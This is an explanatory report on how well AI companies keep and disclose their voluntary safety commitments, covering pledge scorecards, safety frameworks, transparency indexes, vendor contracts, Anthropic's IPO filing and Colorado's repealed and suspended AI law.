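The companies that signed the 2023 White House pledge made eight commitments, most of them worded too loosely to mark simply as kept or broken. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divided them into 30 yes-or-no items, each based on a phrase from the pledge, and scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the item described, so leaks and press reports did not count.

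Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 76% of them. Random scoring would have produced agreement about half the time. The team resolved the disagreement by discussion and attributed much of it to vague wording in the pledge and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

One of the 30 items covers a promise about adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies promised to publish the results when they used such testing to judge whether a model was fit for release. OpenAI earned the point because its safety report on the o1 model included results from outside testers. Amazon described how its staff, outsiders and automated tools had tested its Nova models but did not publish the results, so it scored zero. Adobe also scored zero, although it had disclosed less than Amazon. The researchers found no relevant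 report from it. Earning the point would have raised Amazon's total only from 20 to 21 out of 30.

Only five of the 16 companies earned that point, and only five earned the point for publishing evaluations of severe safety risks. All 16 disclosed their models' capabilities, which also helps them sell the models.

The average total was 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments also varied widely:

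| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models and their safety | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangers | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

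The study's abstract gives 17% for protecting weights. The difference matches the full marks that Palantir received by default because the researchers did not think it developed frontier models. Eight companies that made no audio or image models also got full marks for labelling such content. Removing all these automatic points, and the items they belong to, lowers the overall average only from 53% to about 50%. But it can change individual companies' scores more, since half of Palantir's 14 points were automatic.

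Apart from Palantir, ten companies scored zero on protecting model weights. They may have had good security but not described it, because the details could help a thief. However, at least one company met each of the three security items using public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

Private contracts create a similar problem. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing safety information with the government, through their testing agreements. Palantir and Scale AI sell to the government, but the contract terms were not public, so the researchers could not credit any safety reporting they might have required.

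A company could publish no report and still keep its promise, because the pledge applied only to models more powerful than any already released or, in the September 2023 version, more powerful than the company's own best model. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, whether or not the pledge covered it. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model that may have fallen outside the pledge.

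High scores do not show that the pledge changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 45%. The researchers suspect this is because the pledge was closer to what the first group already did. They recommend that companies report what they have done to meet a commitment six months after making it, so that outsiders can see whether anything changed.

### What twelve safety frameworks promise

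Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied how much companies promise rather than whether they keep their promises. They work at the research organisation SaferAI and scored 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The final score gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

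Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

Some of the shortfall comes from comparing a young industry with ones that have managed risk for decades. To allow for this, Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that matched all of these scores would get 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more by copying commitments that others have already made. Keeping those promises might be harder. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers, and a company with less capable models may find it easy to make strict promises that it is unlikely to have to act on.

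The frameworks were especially weak on independent reporting. All 12 companies scored 0% on whether they promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Scores for sharing test results more generally ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic scoring highest.

The researchers also gave lower marks for discretionary wording, such as "we may consider" instead of "we will". Most frameworks used such wording about pausing development, and no company scored above 50% for clearly committing to stop if its safeguards proved inadequate. For example, xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". xAI could hardly break this promise, because it would decide whether a risk was unjustifiable and could still choose not to act.

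Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study. Both weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testers will test its safeguards | It may show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" law enforcement |
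| Google DeepMind | It will update its safety case after further testing and new analysis of threats | It may update its safety case if it thinks this is necessary |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for speeding up AI research gives twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example | The threshold refers only to "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does so |

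These losses make it harder to hold the companies to their word, but they do not prove that the companies' practices got worse. A company can improve its internal process while simplifying the public description of it.

The scores also do not show whether companies follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A company that makes many promises but does little could outscore a careful company with few written commitments. This may be why other rankings differ. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which considers broader evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

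A later review found more companies weakening their promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company a grade above C+ in its AI Safety Index. Its evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

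### How much companies disclose overall

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers much more than safety promises. It scored 13 companies on 100 items, including training data, computing power, risk tests and the effects of their models after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. This third edition still appeared to be the latest in October 2026, when Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

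The fall probably overstates how much companies cut back. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the criteria changed in 2025. The sample changed too, adding Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

How the researchers collected information also affects the trend. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report and, on average, disclosed new information on about 17 items. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Part of the 2024 rise therefore came from the direct request for reports, and the later fall may be partly due to fewer companies responding. That suggests outside pressure can produce voluntary disclosure, but companies can easily stop cooperating.

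Disclosures that disappeared are better evidence of a decline, because a change in scoring cannot explain them. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. It did not necessarily break a promise, since a company can publish something once without committing to do so again.

Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher on the index than those that had not. The Code was only months old, so the difference may simply mean that more open companies were more willing to sign.

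### Before and after SB 53

No study appears to have compared the safety reports that companies published with new models before and after SB 53 took effect. The closest, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), compares how openly companies revised their frameworks.

Zhu collected the public versions of 12 companies' frameworks and traced individual commitments through 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if, for example, it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied or how strongly it bound the company. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

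In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, companies did not identify 64% of the material changes. For 30%, they did not even mention the type of commitment involved. They also tended to be more open about strengthened commitments, leaving 52% of them unidentified, compared with 70% of weakened ones.

Among existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 new commitments also count as changes. Many frameworks were therefore gaining some commitments while losing others.

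A company's detailed explanation of a revision can still omit many of the changes. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as a revision that the company explained publicly in detail, but Zhu found that the explanation failed to identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained why it had changed its approach but did not list every commitment affected. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its thresholds in the revision that removed the numerical example from its threshold on AI research.

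Zhu split the eight explained revisions by whether the new version came out before or after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026:

| Company | Unidentified changes, before SB 53 | Unidentified changes, after SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% |
| OpenAI | 57% | No revision in the sample |
| Meta | No revision in the sample | 67% |
| Microsoft | No revision in the sample | 86% |
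| Naver | No revision in the sample | 71% |
| All changes together | 60% | 67% |

This does not show that SB 53 made companies less open, because only two companies appear on both sides of the comparison, and they moved in opposite directions. Anthropic's revision changed its voluntary policy, not its SB 53 framework, although excluding that revision still gives 67%. More importantly, SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change, not to list every commitment it altered. A company could therefore comply fully without lowering its score on Zhu's measure.

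xAI made all four remaining revisions, and Zhu found no explanation for any of them. The latest, in June 2026, contained 44 material changes. If SB 53 covered that document, xAI had to publish a justification within 30 days, so this revision is a more direct test of the law than the averages are.

Zhu's results depend heavily on AI models. Claude, made by one of the companies in the sample, helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu resolved the disputed cases. No second person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, but their overall rates were similar.

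Early evidence from another California law, AB 2013 on training data, shows that companies can publish what a law requires and still reveal little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents after the law took effect. Anthropic wrote the most detailed one and tried to cover every requirement, while OpenAI wrote a short one that described its data only in general terms.

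### Broken promises and unpublished ones

A low score on the White House pledge can mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise without publishing any proof. Suppose a share k of companies kept a promise, and a share p of those companies published enough to prove it. If nobody earned a point without keeping the promise, the average score s would be:

s = k × p

The average score for protecting model weights was about 17% without Palantir's automatic points. The score counts only published proof, so it doesn't show how many companies kept the promise. That share would be about 17% if every company that protected its weights had published proof, about 33% if half had, and about 67% if a quarter had.

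The problem is smaller for the commitment to report publicly. A company that kept its test results private broke that commitment, provided that the pledge covered its model and the researchers did not miss a document. The public reporting scores are therefore the study's most useful for judging whether voluntary disclosure works. Few companies published safety evaluations, and that is hard to explain away.

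Scores can also be too high. A company may describe a safeguard it rarely uses, and the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even if other conduct undercut them. For example, Meta earned the child protection point for its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected.

Scoring frameworks does not solve this problem, because a framework describes what a company intends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and there are no standard external audits. Checking a promise requires different records depending on what the company promised:

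| Promise | What outsiders can usually see | What would show whether the company kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | The published results | A full list of the tests, to show whether the company left any out |
| Test a model before release | The company's summary | Dated test records and the version of the model tested |
| Protect model weights | A general description of security | Access logs and the results of attempted break-ins by an auditor |
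| Share risks with a government | At most, that an agreement exists | The government's record of what it received and when |
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Whether the company announces a pause | Internal risk assessments and records of release decisions |

Much of this material is too sensitive to publish, but an auditor could check it privately and release the totals. For example, an auditor might report that 40 of a company's promises came due in a year, and that the company kept 34, broke two and had no adequate records for four. A public scorecard would probably not distinguish the two broken promises from the four without adequate records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

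The need is greatest for models that companies use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes combining brief public disclosures with redacted reports and secure audits like those in other industries. It also warns that companies could treat any list of recommended disclosures as the most they need to do.

Audits would not show whether SB 53 itself changed anything, because a company might have kept the same promises without the law. To estimate the law's effect, researchers could score the safety reports that companies released with new models in 2025 and 2026 on the items SB 53 requires, then compare the change in scores at companies the law covers with the change at similar companies it does not. If the covered companies' average rose from 60 to 75 while the others' rose from 40 to 50, the estimated effect would be five points.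 The estimate would be rough, because SB 53 covers few companies and the others may copy the covered companies' reports. It will also become harder to make after 2026, when the laws in New York and Illinois take effect.

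## Disclosure to buyers and investors instead of the public

Public scorecards don't cover what companies tell their customers in confidence. A hospital buying an AI system can ask for test results the vendor would not publish, and refuse to sign until it sees them. Investors have similar leverage, and before a company sells them shares, American securities law requires it to publish much of what they need to know.

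### Clauses that carry safety information

| Clause | What the supplier owes | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation right | Specified documents, such as test results or a list of known faults | The buyer gets only what it thought to ask for |
| Incident notice | A warning about failures or security breaches within a set time | The supplier decides first whether an event counts |
| Audit right | Access for the buyer or its auditor to inspect records or test the system | The right reveals nothing until the buyer pays for an audit |
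| Warranty | A promise that a stated fact is true | The buyer may never discover that it was false |
| Flow-down clause | Duties that the buyer itself owes to a regulator or customer | It stops at the first supplier that refuses to accept it |

A warranty can be worth having even if the buyer learns little from it. A vendor that warrants "compliance with applicable law" has agreed to bear some of the cost if the promise is false, even though it has not explained how its system works.

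A buyer may not use its audit right if an audit costs more than it is worth to that buyer alone. Suppose an audit costs $60,000 and has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would cost a hospital $400,000. The expected saving is $40,000, so the hospital will not pay for the audit. If five hospitals with the same system split the cost, each pays $12,000 for the same expected saving. But confidentiality terms in their contracts can prevent them from sharing the results.

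### Clauses that a law requires

The EU's AI Act puts most of the duties for a high-risk system on its provider, the company that markets the system under its own name. Providers often build on another company's model, so Article 25 requires the two companies to sign a written agreement setting out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. According to the Act's introductory text, suppliers need not compromise their trade secrets, which gives them grounds to withhold details of their training data.

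The Act thus creates a private duty to disclose, but only to another company. Financial rules also give the regulator rights under the contract. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks' contracts with technology suppliers since January 2025. If a bank relies on a supplier for a critical or important function, the contract must let both the bank and its regulator inspect the supplier, so the bank cannot give up the inspection right in exchange for a lower price.

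Under the European Banking Authority's 2019 outsourcing guidelines, a bank should accept a subcontractor only if the subcontractor gives the bank and its regulator the same access as the vendor does. The guidelines also let banks share audits. In 2023 guidance, American bank regulators recommended that banks negotiate audit rights but did not require it.

Okoro and Radeljić (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that these duties can reach companies outside the EU. If a company in Lagos calculates credit scores for a European lender, the AI Act may apply to it directly. Even if the Act does not apply, the lender may demand evidence of testing, an audit clause and notice of incidents. They also warn that customers may not get full information from vendors because of intellectual property, security concerns or weak contractual rights. Their study draws on legal texts and business scenarios,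 so it shows how pressure to disclose could spread but not how often suppliers accept such terms.

### From a model developer to a hospital

Suppose a software vendor sells hospitals a tool that reads referral letters and ranks patients by urgency. The tool runs on a general-purpose model that the vendor rents from a large developer. The developer's tests show that the updated model sometimes misses the word "not" in long documents, so it can read "not stable" as "stable". The vendor tests the update on short letters and finds no problem. At the hospitals, where letters run to several pages, urgent patients start waiting too long.

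| Information | Who has it first | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The update makes mistakes in long documents | The developer | At the developer, if it owes the vendor only brief release notes |
| The vendor tested only short letters | The vendor | At the vendor, unless the hospital asks how it tested the tool |
| The hospital's letters are long | The hospital | At the hospital, unless it describes its letters to the vendor |
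| Urgent patients waited too long | The hospital | At the vendor, unless it must warn the developer and other hospitals |
| Software ranked the patient's referral | The hospital | At the hospital, unless a law or policy makes it tell patients |

An audit of the vendor might reveal the short test letters, but it would not cover the developer's results unless the vendor's contract with the developer gave access to them. Reporting delays also add up. If each contract allows 72 hours to report a fault, the hospital may learn of it six days after the developer does.

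Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while customers may not know the weaknesses. Confidentiality is one reason for this gap. A disclosure clause cannot help with a risk that nobody has discovered, such as one the supplier does not realise it has created or one that appears only when several companies' technologies interact.

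Reed and colleagues want regulators to hold developers and integrators responsible for their share of the risk but leave the main responsibility with the regulated user. Microsoft, which helped fund the research, sells both AI models and the cloud services they run on, so it has an interest in where that responsibility falls.

In the EU, the ranking tool would probably count as high-risk, and the vendor could then cite Article 25 when asking the developer for test results. Elsewhere it might have to negotiate for them, and most vendors are too small to have much leverage. Anthropic, for example, had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

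### What vendors told American governments

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on what AI vendors tell buyers. It is a study of the FactSheet, a form for buying AI created by the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. The form has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about a system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight, and more than 300 public bodies use it. It is nominally voluntary, but vendors must complete it to join the coalition, which keeps a public registry of the answers.

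The researchers analysed 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including some not open to the public. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials, for about 20 hours in total. Two researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 on four topics, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score on intended use and its limits. Twenty-two forms earned the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Another ten named the kind of data, such as old project files from city permit offices, but rarely said which cities or people the data covered.

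Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of them mentioned a way to measure performance. Other vendors gave a score without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can do little with that number, because if a tenth of a hospital's referrals are urgent, a tool that marks every patient as non-urgent is 90% accurate. No vendor reported a test on a public dataset, which would have made it easier to compare products.

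Vendors also said little about how they governed their AI. Many left the question about their responsible AI strategy blank, gave broken links or wrote that the work was still in progress.

Some officials used the forms to try to judge whether a system was safe enough to buy, and asked about bias in the training data or whether the vendor would train on city data. Others mainly wanted to know whether the product solved their problem. A finance specialist in a small city said, "I don't care about the programming." Because the answers rarely supported a technical judgement, agencies often relied on general certificates such as SOC 2, which covers security and similar controls but not model bias.

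The forms worked better for starting conversations. If a vendor wrote that it controlled bias through mandatory human review, for example, an official could ask what the reviewers did. A city privacy specialist recalled that one vendor had answered in good faith because it trusted the city and knew the form was not a trap.

Vendors often saw the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. They also feared that competitors would read their answers in the registry or through public records requests. Some could not answer because they had built their products on models like GPT-4 and did not know what data the developer had used. The hospital faced the same gap in information passed down the supply chain.

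The sample may make the industry look more open than it is, because all the vendors had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme. The researchers also worked closely with the coalition, and their scores required judgement. Even so, the many empty answers suggest that buyers did not penalise silence enough for the unravelling argument to hold.

The study does not show what the same vendors would disclose in private. Their fear of competitors suggests that they could disclose more under a confidential audit clause. Researchers could test this by comparing a vendor's public form with what it gave the same city under a nondisclosure agreement.

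Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality from these forms alone, and suggest adding independent audits and trial runs. A city could also make the completed form a warranty in its contract, so that a false answer would be a breach. But vendors might then answer even more vaguely, just as penalties under SB 53 may encourage developers to promise less.

### How common are these clauses?

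No public study appears to have counted how often commercial AI contracts contain audit rights, incident notice or compliance warranties. Most of these contracts are private. Companies that sell contract-review software can count the terms in the agreements they process, but their customers are not a random sample, and the companies profit if buyers worry about bad terms.

Many government contracts are public records, so outsiders can study them. In 2018 the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman published a study based on records requests to 42 American agencies. They found that the agencies consistently lacked basic information about the AI they used, including what data had gone into it. Either their contracts gave them no right to this information or they had not exercised that right.

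A count of contract clauses would also have to cover how often buyers use them. If 60% of contracts contained an audit right and 5% of those buyers used it, auditors would have examined the systems in only 3% of contracts.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement covers the company's business, its important contracts and the main risks to investors. Shareholders can sue over serious errors or omissions, so the company has a reason to include bad news. SEC staff also review drafts and can ask for more detail. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the staff had Anthropic's first confidential draft in June 2026, almost five months before the public saw a version.

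Anthropic publicly filed its IPO prospectus on 26 October. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counted 88 risk factors across 93 pages. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival labs that trained their models on Claude's answers. On revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate was new information about how well Anthropic's contracts worked, because a published usage policy cannot show how often customers ignore it.

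A week later, Anthropic amended the filing to warn that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition is one of the policy's tests for a highly capable model, and meeting it can oblige Anthropic to delay or get an outside review. The Arabic-language outlet El Badil reported that Anthropic had not classified any current model as over the threshold and was considering changes to the policy. The company also admitted that it had recognised a past acceleration only after it happened. People following the policy therefore learned from a document for investors that an important safety rule might soon apply and might be rewritten.

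The filing also clarified who controls the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors, while a single share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That matters because the trust is one of the few outside checks in Anthropic's safety policy.

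Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its IPO filing, including the trust agreement and its financing deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out. SEC rules let a company remove terms that it treats as private and that are not material, meaning that a reasonable investor would not consider them important. The rules also generally don't require a company to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless it depends heavily on them.

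None of the exhibits Rijo lists is a customer contract, so the public can see the interest rate on Broadcom's notes but not whether Anthropic promised to warn any hospital or bank about safety incidents. Many large customers have no long-term contract, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. They can leave quickly if they are unhappy with what Anthropic tells them, but they may have few negotiated rights to information.

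The materiality test also leaves out many harms to people other than investors. If a fault in Claude harmed patients and cost Anthropic $5 million, the loss would be about 0.015% of its nine-month revenue, and the company could reasonably decide that investors did not need to know. The filing does mention some risks to ordinary users, but few users will look for them in a 400-page document about shares. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, for example, quotes Anthropic's admission in the filing that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood".

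A long list of risks also does not show which ones are likely. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who notes that companies commonly list many. Anthropic warned that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them, but a buyer cannot learn from this general warning whether the company rushed the tests of a particular model. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in the filing. A developer that stays private and sells no securities to the public does not have to file a registration statement.

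### Who would hear about the hospital's fault?

Suppose the ranking tool delays treatment for 40 patients before the hospital notices. Who finds out depends on which duties apply:

| Route | Who could learn about the fault | Who could still be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident clause between vendor and hospital | The vendor and the hospital | Other hospitals, the developer and patients |
| Shared audit | The hospitals that paid for it | Hospitals that could not afford to join, and patients |
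| Inspection right like those in finance | The hospital and its regulator | The public |
| Public form like the FactSheet | Anyone, if the vendor updates its answers | Everyone, if the vendor answers vaguely |
| Securities filing | Investors and the public, if the cost is material | Everyone, if the cost is small |
| SB 53 | Nobody, because the harm falls far outside its definitions | Everyone |

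The patients are the hardest people to reach through any of these routes because they are not buyers and usually not investors. A separate public duty can reach them. For example, since 2014 English law has required public hospitals to tell patients about certain incidents that harm them, whatever the hospitals' contracts with suppliers say.

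## What follows when a legal duty is repealed or loosely drafted

A public duty like the one on English hospitals helps patients only while it is in force and organisations accept that it covers them. In May 2026 Colorado repealed a broad set of AI duties before they had taken effect. Lawyers predicted that companies would keep doing much of what the old law would have required. This makes Colorado the closest American test of whether private duties fill a gap in the law, but there are no measurements so far.

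### What Colorado dropped, kept and added

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as whether they got a job, a loan or a home. It required developers, which build the systems, and deployers, which use them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects people because of race, sex, age or another protected trait.

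Suppose a bank used a vendor's software to score loan applicants. The vendor would have had to tell the bank how it tested the software for bias, and publish a statement about how it managed the risk. If the vendor later found the software had probably discriminated, it would have had 90 days to warn the state's attorney general and every customer it knew of. The bank would have had to run a risk management programme and assess the software's impact at least once a year.

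Even under this law, the public would not have seen the impact assessments. The attorney general could demand them, but the act exempted them from the state's open records law.

The replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It removes most of the duties to look for problems but keeps most of those to inform the people affected.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
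|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme and yearly impact assessment | Deployers | Dropped |
| Public website statement about systems and risks | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Warning to the attorney general about discrimination | Developers and deployers, within 90 days | Dropped |
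| Documents from developer to deployer | Uses, training data, limitations, bias tests and safeguards | Kept, without the bias tests and safeguards |
| Notice to people before a decision | Deployers | Kept |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | The main reasons, the system's role and the data used | Kept, with a 30-day deadline, but without the main reasons |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
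| Notice to deployers of important updates | No specific duty | Added |
| Contract terms that shift liability for discrimination | No rule | Void if they cover a party's own discrimination |
| Time to fix a violation | A defence for companies that found and fixed it themselves | 60 days after a warning, in most cases, until 2030 |

The 2024 act required developers to disclose "known or reasonably foreseeable" limitations, while its replacement covers only known ones. A vendor that never tests its software for bias therefore has less to disclose than one that does.

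The replacement also covers more companies. It removed an exemption for many banks, and it applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision, which Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes as a lower threshold than the old one. The requirements for hospitals are lighter. A Colorado hospital that used software to rank patients by urgency would only have to give them a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

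Colorado's rules may restore some of what the legislature removed. An October draft would have required companies to give people the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*. An earlier draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also have required a vendor that builds on another developer's system to get that developer's documents and pass them on to customers.

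That would help keep information from getting stuck partway down a supply chain. But the developer has to provide these documents only if it sold or promoted its system for important decisions about people. A company that offers a general-purpose model might not have to provide any, and the vendor would then have nothing to pass on.

### Liability that a contract cannot move

The ban on shifting liability restricts private contracts directly. If someone wins a discrimination claim over a decision that software influenced, the court divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their fault. Neither can rely on a contract to shift its share to the other. Holland & Knight (2026) told companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

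Suppose the bank's software has a 30% chance of leading to a $1 million award, and a bias test costing the vendor $100,000 would cut that chance to 10%. The test would reduce the two companies' expected liability by $200,000. If the vendor would bear 60% of the fault, its share of that reduction is $120,000, which is more than the test costs, so it has a reason to run the test. If the contract made the bank cover the vendor's share, the vendor would save nothing by testing and would probably skip it.

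Under the ban, the vendor can still buy insurance, which weakens its incentive to test its software unless the insurer charges less for tested software. The parties can also still divide other kinds of loss by contract.

The contract may also make the bank cover the vendor's costs if the bank used the software for a purpose the vendor never intended. The statute allows this term only if the vendor gave the bank the documents the law requires, which gives vendors a reason to disclose.

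A company can't transfer its legal duties to a contractor. Under the October draft, an employer that hired from a staffing firm's AI-generated shortlist was still responsible for complying with the law, although it could pay the staffing firm to help.

### A statute suspended by agreement

The 2024 act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April, and the US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, according to Mondaq. The Justice Department argued that the act compelled companies to speak and forced them to take race and sex into account.

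Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case. He did not fight for the right to enforce the law in the meantime. A magistrate judge granted the request on 27 April in a two-page order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

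The order bars Weiser from investigating or penalising any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, for example, the state could not act against a company for breaking the law on or before 15 March, even if Colorado won. The order therefore excuses some violations permanently instead of only delaying the penalties.

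Weiser's agreement not to enforce the law also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. He agreed to this before legislators introduced the replacement, which they did four days after the order.

This shows that a party with enough power can negotiate its way out of a statute too, at least for a time. The judge found that the pause would not harm anyone outside the case. But the job applicants and borrowers the law was meant to protect were not parties to the case, and no party had a reason to argue on their behalf.

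The agreement was still more open than a waiver in a private contract, because anyone could read the order and the legislature debated and voted on the replacement separately. Weiser might also have delayed enforcement without the lawsuit. In the joint request, which StateScoop quotes, he said he did not intend to enforce the law until his office had finished writing the rules.

Colorado adopted those rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. xAI then had 28 days to ask the court to block the law, though Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) cautions that it might not ask. The order pausing enforcement does not say when the pause would end in that case. The new law can therefore take effect on 1 January while the state still cannot enforce it.

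Enforcement may be light even after the pause. The legislature gave Weiser's office $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. The office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group that wanted a formal grace period, that this promise isn't binding. Businesses therefore can't rely on it, and the public can't easily hold the office to it.

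### Will companies keep the deleted practices?

The law firm Goodwin predicts that the new law may lead companies to adopt the governance measures that the legislature deleted. A bank cannot properly explain a loan decision if it does not understand how its software reached a score. A vendor that can no longer pass its liability to customers will want evidence that it took care. Other laws, such as Colorado's privacy act, may still require some companies to assess their systems.

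A second legal analysis, in Mondaq, also says the case for investing in AI governance remains strong. Both predictions are plausible, but law firms earn money by advising on such programmes. Companies also have a good reason not to invest, because a bias test with a bad result can become evidence against them in court. Under the new law, such a result also creates a known limitation that a developer must disclose.

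Most of the pressure Goodwin's argument describes comes from the new statute, discrimination law and privacy law, so the argument also doesn't show that private governance can replace law. If companies keep their assessments because of these laws, the private practice complements the law.

Companies could keep doing assessments without disclosing them. A bank, for example, could continue its yearly assessments without telling the attorney general that one had found discrimination, and could take down the public statement it had prepared for its website. Even if Goodwin is right about what companies do internally, outsiders could still learn less than they would have under the 2024 act.

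The public statements would be the easiest to test. Researchers could use web archives to find companies that posted one before May 2026 and check whether it was still there a year later. For impact assessments, they would need to survey the same companies confidentially over time, preferably with dated documents to support the answers.

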